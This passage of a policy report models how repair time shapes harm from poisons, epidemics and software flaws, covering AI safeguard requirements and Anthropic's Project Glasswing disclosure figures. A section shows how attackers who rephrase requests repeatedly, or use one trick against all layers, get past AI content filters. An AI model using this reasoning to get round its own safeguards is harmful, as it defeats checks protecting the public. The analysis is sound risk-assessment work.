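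How well the whole system would work is hard to tell. In 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the health department doesn't collect information on whether local authorities can meet its preparedness standards, which include mass medical care. The finding is about emergencies in general, but it means the department has no national overview of who could use the antidotes properly. More containers are unlikely for now. According to *CHEMPACK Essentials Training* (2024), from NPAIHB, a health organisation run by Native American tribes, the programme is not expanding and a new site can get a container only if another site returns one.

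### How new antidotes win approval

Researchers can't poison volunteers to find out whether an antidote works. Since 2002 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a procedure for such cases, known as the Animal Rule. It lets the agency accept evidence of effectiveness from animals if four conditions hold:

1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the poison causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
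2. The drug works in more than one species that should react as humans do, or in one species that researchers understand especially well.
3. The study measures something that matters for people, usually survival or the prevention of serious injury.
4. The data allow doctors to choose an effective dose for humans.

The manufacturer still has to test the antidote's safety in people, usually healthy volunteers who have not been poisoned. It also has to study how well the antidote works in patients if an emergency makes that possible.

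The United States approved hydroxocobalamin, a cyanide antidote, this way in December 2006. In the main experiment, 3 of 17 dogs survived cyanide poisoning without the drug, while all 18 that received the higher of two doses did. French doctors had also used the drug for years on people rescued from fires, because smoke often contains cyanide. France had licensed it in 1996.

For some drugs, researchers can avoid the problem by testing them on patients who have the same symptoms for another reason. Nerve agents cause long seizures, and so does epilepsy. In a trial that began in 2009, US paramedics treated 893 patients with prolonged seizures. An injection of the sedative midazolam into a muscle stopped the seizures in 73% of patients before they reached hospital, compared with 63% for the usual drug, which paramedics had to inject into a vein. The FDA approved midazolam for such seizures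 in 2018, although doctors had used it as a sedative since the 1980s. New York State added midazolam to its CHEMPACK containers during a shortage of diazepam, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center's *NYS CHEMPACK Overview* (2023).

Both drugs were already in use somewhere, but US approval still took about a decade. An entirely new antidote would probably take at least as long. The FDA can allow emergency use sooner, as it did in April 2017 for an atropine injector that CHEMPACK now stocks, but the injector was a new device for a very old drug.

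Results from poisoned patients sometimes cast doubt on animal studies. Doctors in Sri Lanka gave either pralidoxime or a placebo to 235 people who had swallowed pesticides. About 25% of the patients on pralidoxime died, compared with 16% on the placebo, though the difference could be due to chance. Such patients often reach hospital hours after swallowing a large dose, so pralidoxime may still help against nerve agents when paramedics give it within minutes. But the trial is a reason to be careful about relying on a drug that has done well only in the laboratory.

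### Adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the Salisbury attack was already illegal. The treaty also has schedules, which list chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules, and Novichoks were not on it in 2018.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018, more than seven months after the attack. Russia objected at first. It agreed once the other countries had accepted its own proposal to list further chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The member states adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the date announced in the *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) by the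 OPCW, which oversees the treaty.

The whole process took 27 months from the attack. The longest step was the 13 months of negotiation between the first proposal and the vote. Listing a chemical does not help people already poisoned, but it can make a later attack harder to prepare. Twenty-seven months was still quick for this treaty, whose schedules had not changed since it took effect in 1997.

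### What limits the number of victims

Unlike a virus, a nerve agent does not multiply. Norman Govan, a decontamination chemist at the British government's defence laboratory, told Chemistry World that people in Salisbury passed on less of the poison with each touch. The amount of a poison usually limits how many people it can harm, even if nobody responds.

Delay therefore does most of its harm early. In the simulation by De Rouck and colleagues, deaths rose sharply between about 11 and 13 minutes and then levelled off. By then the team was too late for most of the people it could have saved, so arriving another hour later would have changed little.

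Chemical harm can still be large. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Attackers can also strike again, and a bottle of poison that responders miss can injure someone months later, as in Amesbury. Keeping dangerous chemicals away from attackers is therefore especially important. However, GAO warns that the end of a federal security programme for US chemical plants has left a gap that poses substantial risks.

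Extra time before AI models can give dangerous help with chemistry would be useful mainly for this kind of prevention and for preparing a response. CHEMPACK took more than five years to grow from a trial into a national programme. A poison that its drugs do not treat would require a new antidote, which could take a decade to develop. Even so, OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations over chemical ones because it considers the potential biological harm more severe.

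## How repair time changes expected harm

Suppose a fix arrives 30 days later than planned. If attackers are breaking into websites through an open flaw, they have 30 more days to do it. If a virus's infections double every five days, 64 times as many people will have caught it. If someone released a nerve agent, the delay makes almost no difference, because the worst injuries happened within the first hour.

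A simple model shows where these differences come from. Its inputs are illustrative. They show how the model behaves and are not forecasts.

### The model

Expected harm is the average over everything that might happen, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For a single threat, such as one software flaw, let

- *H* be the expected harm
- *a*(*t*) be the number of attacks that attackers attempt on day *t*
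- *s*(*t*) be the share of systems or people still exposed on day *t*
- *D* be the average damage from an attack that succeeds
- *R* be the remediation time in days.

If attackers pick their targets at random, a share *s*(*t*) of the day's attacks hits someone who is still exposed. Adding up all the days gives

*H* = *D* × Σ *a*(*t*) × *s*(*t*).

For example, if there are two attacks a day, half of all systems are exposed, and each successful attack causes $10,000 in damage, the expected harm is $10,000 a day.

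Published models of software attacks have a similar form. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) multiplies the number of active attackers by the rate at which each one exploits a flaw, and sums the result from the flaw's creation until the patch is complete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. This formula has no separate term for repair time, but a faster fix would lower the chance of success, since an attack on a patched system fails.

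### Three ways harm depends on remediation time

Take a flaw that attackers exploit at a steady rate, one victim at a time. To keep things simple, assume that everyone is exposed until day *R* and nobody is afterwards. The sum then has *R* equal terms, so

*H* = *a* × *D* × *R*.

Harm grows in proportion to remediation time. A fix that takes ten times as long allows ten times the harm.

If the harm spreads by itself, the attack rate isn't steady, because each victim can infect others. Let *I* be the number of infections at the start and *T* the time in which the total doubles. With *D* as the average damage per infection,

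*H* = *D* × *I* × 2<sup>*R*/*T*</sup>.

Every extra *T* days doubles the harm, however long the response has already taken.

The third case is an attack that injures people almost at once. Let *D* now be the damage if nobody responds, and let *m* be the average time before an injury becomes irreversible. If injuries become irreversible at a constant rate, help that arrives after a time *R* is too late for

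*H* = *D* × (1 − e<sup>−*R*/*m*</sup>).

With *m* at ten minutes, 39% of the harm is already irreversible after five minutes and 95% after half an hour. Moving antidotes from twelve hours away to one hour away would prevent less than 1% of the harm, while getting them there in five minutes instead of thirty would prevent more than half. (People with milder poisoning have longer, so for them *m* is larger.)

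The table compares the three cases, with the harm from a ten-day remediation time set to 1.

| Type of harm | 10 days | 50 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacks at a steady rate | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Spreading, doubles every five days | 1 | 256 | 262,144 |
| Injury within minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Preparation matters far more than later repair for immediate harm, but Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society more resilient to AI-related harm as uneven and largely untested. Slow repair does matter if attackers use the same poison repeatedly, because a new antidote can still protect later victims. The harm from a series of attacks therefore grows roughly in proportion to *R*.

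Exponential growth has to end eventually. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, describe two ways this happens. A virus can run short of people to infect. If each patient would infect three others in a population without immunity, cases start to fall once two thirds of people are immune. People may also change their behaviour long before that. In the model, they avoid contact when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, so daily deaths settle on a plateau while most people are still susceptible.

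On such a plateau, roughly the same number of people die each day, so harm is proportional to remediation time, as it is for the software flaw. People also bear the burden of avoiding each other until the harm is remedied. But a plateau isn't stable. In most of the 17 US states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began moving around more before deaths peaked. Fatigue could explain this. If people give up their precautions while most of them lack immunity, exponential growth can resume.

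### A software flaw with an unfixed remainder

In practice, owners patch their systems at different times. Suppose they patch 90% of systems over time, with a half-life of 43 days, so that half of these systems are still vulnerable after 43 days and a quarter after 86. The other 10% stay vulnerable for three years, until their owners replace them. The 43 days are Verizon's median time for full patching in companies, used here as a half-life.

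If attacks come at a steady rate, harm depends on the number of exposure-days, the time for which an average system stays open. For a share that shrinks with a constant half-life, the average is the half-life divided by ln 2, or about 0.69. That makes 62 days, more than the half-life because some owners take very long. Three years are 1,095 days, so the total is

0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 1,095 ≈ 56 + 109 ≈ 165 exposure-days per system.

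The slowest tenth of systems accounts for two thirds of the exposure. Cutting the repair half-life from 43 to 21.5 days removes 28 exposure-days, or about 17% of the total, while cutting the share of systems left unfixed from 10% to 5% removes about 31%.

The same pattern can appear even when most users update quickly. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) used this method for Firefox and found that the first 80% of users took 3.4 days on average to update, after which adoption almost stopped. If the remaining 20% had taken 30 days on average (an invented figure), they would have accounted for more than two thirds of all exposure-days.

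Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, also account for the time attackers need to develop an attack. They multiply the share of unpatched systems by the probability that a working attack exists. They used data from earlier studies, in which half of the patches were installed within about 100 days. For flaws that become public before there is a patch, the exploitable share of systems peaked at 41% after 55 days and was still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly made little difference. Installing them five times as fast helped much more, even if attackers could write attacks instantly. Lohn and Jackson assume that every system is eventually patched, so they probably understate exposure in later years.

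The 165 days are misleading if attackers lose interest in old flaws. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) fitted a curve to records of exploited flaws and recommends testing a range of decline rates. At the steep end of that range, the attack rate is proportional to 1/√*t*, so the rate on day 90 is about a tenth of the rate on day 1. The next table shows how much harm four changes would prevent in the example, under both a steady and a falling attack rate.

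| Change | Steady attack rate | Falling attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the half-life to 21.5 days | 17% | 19% |
| Halve the unfixed remainder to 5% | 31% | 14% |
| Replace unfixed systems after 18 months | 33% | 10% |
| Block all attacks in the first week | 4% | 27% |

If the attack rate falls over time, systems that remain unpatched account for about a third of the harm instead of two thirds. Faster patching still prevents only about a fifth of the harm, because many attacks now happen before even fairly quick owners have installed the patch. Temporary protection during the first days, such as a firewall rule, becomes the most useful of the four measures.

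It is unclear which column will fit better in future. Attackers may have abandoned old flaws partly because finding the remaining targets took too much work, and AI agents can do this work cheaply. If so, the attack rate would fall more slowly, and old unpatched systems would matter more.

### An epidemic that doubles every five days

If 100 infections double every five days, the total reaches about 100,000 after 50 days (ten doublings) and about 100 million after 100 days (twenty doublings).

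A vaccine that arrives on day 100 comes very late in this epidemic. If a dose takes ten days to work, total infections reach 400 million before the first people vaccinated are protected. If infections kept doubling, they would exceed the world's population within about a month of the vaccine's arrival, so the virus would run out of people to infect at about the time health services were giving out the first doses.

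Now suppose testing, isolation and distancing begin on day 20, when there are 1,600 infections, and lengthen the doubling time from five days to twenty. On day 100 there are about 26,000 infections instead of 100 million. The vaccine takes just as long, but almost everyone is still uninfected when it arrives. Even a vaccine that took 250 days would arrive after fewer than five million infections.

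Some epidemics double faster than every five days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened. New measures took at least nine days to show up in the case numbers, and in that time cases could grow eightfold. Other epidemics grow much more slowly. At the pace seen between mid-September and the end of November 2026, confirmed Bundibugyo cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would take more than three months to double. The harm from delay therefore depends on how fast the disease is spreading, which varies greatly among biological threats.

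More detailed models support the conclusion about vaccines. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* (Whittaker, Barnsley and colleagues, 2025) simulated a pandemic of a new coronavirus in which a vaccine against it became available after either 100 or 250 days. If nobody slowed the spread, the two timetables gave similar results. With the 250-day vaccine alone, 8.6 people per 1,000 died. Stockpiling a second vaccine that works against many related viruses, and giving it to people over 60 soon after the new virus was detected, cut this to 3.85. For a much less contagious virus, the stockpile made little difference, because the 250-day vaccine arrived before the virus had spread widely.

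The stockpiled vaccine in this simulation doesn't exist yet, and its effectiveness is a guess. Still, the result suggests that stockpiling a vaccine can be worthwhile even if it works less well than one developed later.

*Modeling vaccination rollouts, SARS-CoV-2 variants and the requirement for non-pharmaceutical interventions* compared vaccination with non-pharmaceutical interventions in Italy between April 2021 and January 2022. Projected deaths depended on both.

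| | Weak restrictions | Strict restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| No vaccination | 298,000 | 30,000 |
| Fast vaccination | 51,000 | 18,000 |

Strict restrictions without vaccines did better than fast vaccination with weak restrictions, and the combination did best. These results are for a country where the virus was already widespread, so they don't show what either measure would do at the start of an outbreak.

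Barnsley and colleagues estimate that a 100-day vaccine would have prevented 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths. This estimate also depends on slower spread, because it assumes that countries kept their historical restrictions. In the model, lifting restrictions early, once countries had vaccinated enough people, reduces the number of deaths prevented to 5.8 million but shortens restrictions by an average of 70 days per country. CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* likewise presents the vaccine together with earlier detection and measures that slow the spread.

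A day saved in detecting an outbreak is worth as much as a day saved in developing a vaccine, and it may be far cheaper. In the example, noticing the outbreak five days earlier would halve the number of infections at every later stage if the rest of the response also happened that much earlier. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated an outbreak that began with 100 exposed people, in which officials adjusted restrictions to the latest case counts. Cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80% and allowed slightly milder restrictions on average.

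### How much harm safeguards have to stop

A developer can't make hospitals replace their pumps or speed up a vaccine trial, but it can make attacks less likely. The model shows how effective safeguards have to be. Let *L* be the highest level of expected harm that society tolerates, and suppose that releasing the model without safeguards would cause *k* times as much. If safeguards stop a share *q* of the harm, what remains is (1 − *q*) × *k* × *L*. For this to be no more than *L*,

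*q* ≥ 1 − 1/*k*.

If unprotected harm is *k* times the tolerated level, safeguards have to stop half of it when *k* = 2, 90% when *k* = 10, and 99.9% when *k* = 1,000.

Remediation time affects *k*. Suppose that harm from a software flaw is just tolerable if the fix takes ten days. With a steady attack rate, a 100-day fix makes *k* = 10, so safeguards have to stop 90% of the harm. With a 1,000-day fix, they have to stop 99%. For an epidemic that doubles every five days, 50 extra days raise *k* from 1 to about 1,000. For a fast poison, a slower cure hardly changes *k*, but the requirement can still be very strict if the poison could injure many people.

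Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving any customer access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They compared this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risks. That gives *k* ≈ 68, so safeguards would have to stop about 98.5% of the added harm. This matches their finding that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

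The percentage is less certain than it looks because the estimate behind it scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Across that range, safeguards would have to stop between about 93% and 99% of the added harm. The estimate also leaves out everything that AI does for defenders. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain, and safeguards would still have to stop about 95% of it. Finally, the $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones.

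The formula also needs a value for *L*, which developers have mostly not provided. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm that a company accepts. It found that companies seemed to use only capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised OpenAI's rules for defining severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) without setting a maximum acceptable probability for it. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-critical industries usually judge risks by severity times likelihood, whereas AI developers use capability as a stand-in for both.

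A capability threshold reflects remediation time only if the people setting it take that time into account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes something like this for models that anyone can download. It treats a threshold as crossed when a release creates more exposure than society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable in a country that repairs harm quickly and unacceptable in one that doesn't. This is sensible in principle, but people in both countries can download the model, so the decision would have to be based on the slower country.

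### Attackers who adapt

The model assumes that attackers choose targets at random. In practice, they can scan the internet for systems that still have the flaw. If they always find one, every attack succeeds until no exposed systems remain, and the 165 exposure-days in the software example become 1,095. Patching still protects the owners who do it, but the attackers move on to the others. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the remaining systems may not be worth attacking.

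Attackers can also work backwards from a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In the model in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), they can either find a flaw themselves or wait for the patch. Once the patch is out, each attack does less damage as more people install it. The model assumes that attackers care only about causing damage and that attacks cost them nothing. Real attackers have costs and would attack less, so Landolt and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on harm.

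Adaptation is a bigger problem for the safeguard formula, because *q* is a share of harm and not a share of blocked requests. Suppose that a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests and an attacker can rephrase a request 20 times. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, the attacker gets through with a probability of

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 88%.

To stop 90% of such attackers, the filter would have to stop about 99.5% of individual attempts. Account checks help because they let a developer ban people after a few suspicious requests, which takes away most of their attempts.

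*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that some attackers won't need the model, because governments and organised criminals may steal a comparable one, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign competitor's. If such attackers cause 5% of the expected harm, safeguards on one model can stop at most 95% of it. That is enough for *k* = 10 but not for *k* = 1,000. A developer could reasonably leave this harm out of *k*, because releasing its model didn't cause the harm. But then *k* changes as other models catch up, and safeguards on any one model matter only while it is ahead.

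### Failures that happen together

Developers often combine several safeguards. If three independent layers each stop 90% of the harm, together they stop 99.9%, which would meet the requirement for *k* = 1,000. But suppose a single trick defeats all three, and attackers who know it account for 1% of the harm. The layers together then stop only about 98.9%, and eleven times the tolerated harm gets through.

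Many risk models leave out failures of this kind. Anterola and colleagues ignore correlation between the stages of a cyberattack, and Commey assumes that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes for a restricted model independently of each other. A thief who published stolen weights would break that assumption by giving everyone access at once.

Harm also depends on whether victims fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computer systems this year. The expected number of failures is ten whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If all the hospitals use the same vulnerable software, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once and patients have nowhere to go. Using a fixed damage per attack, *D*, does not capture this difference. Commey's model partly addresses it by letting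 harm rise more than proportionally as attackers' advantage over defenders grows.

### Rare disasters and unknown attack rates

Averages are hard to estimate when most of the damage comes from rare events. Suppose 999 attacks out of 1,000 cause $10,000 of damage each and one causes $1 billion. The true average is about $1 million. But someone who studies 300 attacks has a 74% chance of seeing no $1 billion attack, and would then estimate the average at $10,000. Their estimate of *k* would be a hundred times too low, and a developer that believed it needed to stop 90% of the harm would actually need to stop 99.9%.

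For this reason *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to build in safety margins. If *k* might be ten times the estimate, they can plan for that value, which raises a 90% requirement to 99%. Even with a margin, expected harm may be the wrong thing to limit. The certain loss of 1,000 lives has the same expected harm as a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion. Many people would consider the second worse, because a loss on that scale could leave nobody able to repair it. Developers could set a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, which a risk threshold based on both likelihood and severity allows.

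Attack rates are often the least certain input. For cybercrime, researchers can use incident reports and surveys of victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fills gaps with a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's, and also experiments with using AI models to simulate the experts. Researchers can later check such estimates against yearly figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If the figures show no increase, something in the model is wrong. Biological attacks are too rare for this kind of check, and Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to give a figure for biological risk.

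Not knowing the attack rate matters less for some comparisons than for others. If two software flaws differ only in that one takes ten times as long to fix, that one causes ten times the expected harm, whatever *a* and *D* are, because both cancel out. They don't cancel out in a comparison between software and biology, because both may differ. Suppose a biological threat takes ten times as long to counter as a software flaw but leads to attacks a thousandth as often. If each attack does the same damage, the biological threat causes a hundredth of the expected harm. If each does a million times the damage, it causes ten thousand times the expected harm.

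## Giving defenders access first

Releasing a model that finds software flaws changes both the number of attacks and how long flaws take to fix, because maintainers can use the model too. A staged release gives maintainers time to fix flaws before attackers get the model.

That time is useful only to the extent that defenders use it to reduce exposure. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws at once. Maintainers write 20 patches a week, and owners install each patch six weeks after it comes out. Assume for simplicity that attackers can use the flaws only after the wider release, and that they can then use every flaw that remains. The table gives exposure in flaw-weeks, so a flaw that stays open for ten weeks after the wider release counts as ten.

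| Head start | Flaws open at wider release | Exposure afterwards, in flaw-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| 26 weeks | 600 | 9,000 |
| 26 weeks, with installation after three weeks | 540 | 7,300 |
| 26 weeks, with 40 patches a week | 200 | 500 |

A six-month head start lets maintainers fix only 40% of the flaws, but it removes 71% of the exposure because they also reach the other 600 sooner after the wider release. Doubling the patching rate removes almost all of the remaining exposure. A model that searched for flaws faster would not change these results, and the head start would not reduce exposure at all if nobody wrote patches.

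Fixing a flaw also helps only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Separate searches often turn up the same flaws, which suggests that attackers often would. Three groups reported the PHP flaw within two weeks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. So patches take opportunities away from attackers, and a flaw that sits in a queue for months may not stay secret.

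### The economics of disclosure deadlines

Security researchers had a version of this problem long before AI. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately. If the researcher stays silent indefinitely, the vendor has little reason to hurry, but publishing immediately tells attackers about the flaw before users can protect themselves. The usual compromise is a 90-day deadline, after which the researcher publishes the flaw whether or not the vendor has patched it. If a patch comes earlier, researchers typically wait about 45 more days so users can install it.

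*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a deadline for publishing a vulnerability and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, because working faster costs it more and it bears only part of its users' losses. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor because publication brings more attacks.

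A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. While the flaw is secret, users lose 1 unit a day, because a few attackers find it by themselves. After publication they lose 10 units a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, and writing a patch in *t* days costs it 2,025/*t* units. Without a deadline, it chooses the *t* that minimises

2,025/*t* + *t*/4,

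which is 90 days. Counting all of the users' losses, the best time would be 45 days.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Users' losses | Cost of patching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | 90 | 23 | 113 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Day 10 | Day 28 | 195 | 71 | 266 |

With a 45-day deadline, the vendor finishes on time because taking another day would cost it 2.5 units and save only about one. With a ten-day deadline, finishing on time would be so expensive that the vendor chooses to miss the deadline, and users spend 18 days exposed to a public flaw, which leaves them worse off than if there had been no deadline.

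If AI makes attackers four times as likely to find the flaw by themselves, the best patching time in the example falls from 45 days to about 22. If AI also makes patches cheaper, the time falls further. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also shortens deadlines. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, the company will normally publish high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90 for all. It aims for seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days, and the company can adjust the deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex.

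The theory fits a software company better than a group of volunteers. A company can assign more programmers when a deadline approaches, but volunteers may have nobody to add, and then the deadline makes the flaw public without speeding up the repair. PHP's team took 71 days to fix a flaw it considered urgent, so it would have missed a 30-day deadline even with the extension.

Each flaw also has its own deadline, so a maintainer who receives fifty reports has fifty deadlines. Anthropic therefore tries to agree on a manageable pace before it sends many reports to one project. This eases the maintainer's workload, but because the deadline period starts only when Anthropic sends a report, a flaw can wait on Anthropic's list with no deadline until then.

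### Project Glasswing from April to November 2026

Anthropic's models were finding serious flaws before the project began. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, and on 7 April Anthropic gave it to selected defenders instead of the public.

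By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic reports that several partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of which were high-severity or critical.

Partners at first had to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes criticism that this left smaller organisations exposed, and Anthropic then let partners share what they found. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that the partners had asked for the confidentiality themselves. A firm has good reason to hide flaws in its own products, but if the flaw is in a component that thousands of others use, hiding it keeps those other users from protecting themselves.

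Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the scan had found 23,019 candidate flaws. The next table tracks those the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, according to that assessment | 1,587 |
| Real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
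| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 are not a subset of the 1,094, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Anthropic sent 1,129 of these, including 175 that the model rated high or critical. Most candidates remained unpatched for several reasons: assessors had not reached most of them, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and maintainers had patched only one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about.

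High-severity and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include finished repairs, so it probably understates how long patching takes, like Verizon's median for company networks. Some maintainers had already asked for reports to be sent more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code did not have to wait for volunteers, and they patched many more flaws, even with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers of the company's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison with the 75 is rough because the 2,100 include flaws of any severity.

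CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to the project in June. The company expected models with similar hacking ability to become more common within six to twelve months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. If that is right, the defenders' head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. The release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June did not end it, because the model's classifiers kept most of the hacking ability from the public.

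Later changes brought in more defenders and more money. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security would include Mythos 5 and that a $35 million fund would help secure open-source software. In October, the company opened three levels of access that any security team can apply for, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing, a project for chosen partners, became part of this standing application system when its members moved to the level called Specialized Access.

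As of 2 November, the date of the latest count, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the May figures as 1,596 and 97 in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share of reported flaws with a patch therefore doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched roughly 23 flaws a week over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, though some reports are false alarms and Anthropic misses some patches.

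The longer queue means that maintainers have used only a small part of the head start so far. It does not mean that software has become less safe, because the flaws were there before the model found them.

### The dispute over the patch counts

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was unimpressed by the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a fantastic PR move, noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch and found something "fishy" about the data. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

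Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to unannounced patches, overworked maintainers and timing, since most reports were well short of their 90-day deadlines. The timing explanation is now weaker. By November, all the reports it had sent by 22 May were more than 160 days old, and those reports alone outnumber all the patches so far by more than two to one.

Schneier's objection about secrecy is harder to satisfy, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses it with a public ledger that contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Nobody can reconstruct the flaw from the fingerprint. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's claims until it publishes the details, and then anyone can check that they match the earlier fingerprint.

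In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck analyst Garrity (2026) counted 27 fixed flaws in June and ten undisclosed flaws past the 90-day deadline. By September the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws, but Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The dashboard counts a patch once it exists, while details stay out of the ledger until the disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after the patch under the older rules. Anthropic has not explained the gap directly. The dashboard's figure may well be right, but in September outsiders could find only about half of the patches it counted in the ledger.

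Garrity also doubts that the findings are as good as Anthropic claims. Among flaws that both the model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In an early case, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five findings, only one of which was a security flaw. This is a good reason not to rely on the model's severity ratings without checking them.

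Garrity also argued, less convincingly, that the September ledger suggested many findings were not real, because it had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company also withdraws an entry when someone else already knew about the flaw, or when editing the details creates a new entry. It also reports that three totals fell between October and November because many reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings. Lowering the totals this way raises the share of flaws counted as patched, even if no new patches are written.

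Much of the disagreement comes down to the denominator.

| Date and severity | Patched | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, high and critical | 75 | 530 reported | 14% |
| May, high and critical | 75 | About 3,900 that Anthropic expected to prove real and serious | 2% |
| September, all | 202 in the ledger | 26,153 candidates | 0.8% |
| September, all | 421 on the dashboard | 26,153 candidates | 1.6% |
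| November, all | 629 | 5,087 reported | 12% |
| November, all | 629 | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched is the fairest measure of maintainers, because they can't patch flaws they haven't heard of. The share of candidates patched covers the whole process, including Anthropic's own queue, but it counts false alarms as unrepaired flaws. It also falls whenever the model finds flaws faster than people patch them, even if patching is speeding up. The best denominator for measuring the value of a head start would be the number of flaws that attackers with a similar model would find and use, but nobody knows that number. The estimate of 3,900 is the closest, and by that measure progress in May was about 2%.

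None of the six figures shows whether patches have been installed. Anthropic notes that a patch on its dashboard may not be in wide use. In a June summary of its research, Anthropic attributes a large part of real-world harm to flaws that are public but patched on only some devices. Attackers can exploit these flaws by studying the patch, even without Mythos. If the wider release comes a week after a patch, most company networks will still be vulnerable.

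The figures also leave out Glasswing's partners, who may have fixed far more flaws in their own products. Mozilla made 271 repairs in one version of Firefox, equal to more than a third of the November total for 680 open-source projects, and Firefox installs them automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, examined flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations and attributes part of a recent spike to flaws becoming easier to find, though other causes may have contributed. The open-source figures are therefore best read as showing what happens when more people find flaws than repair them.

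### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

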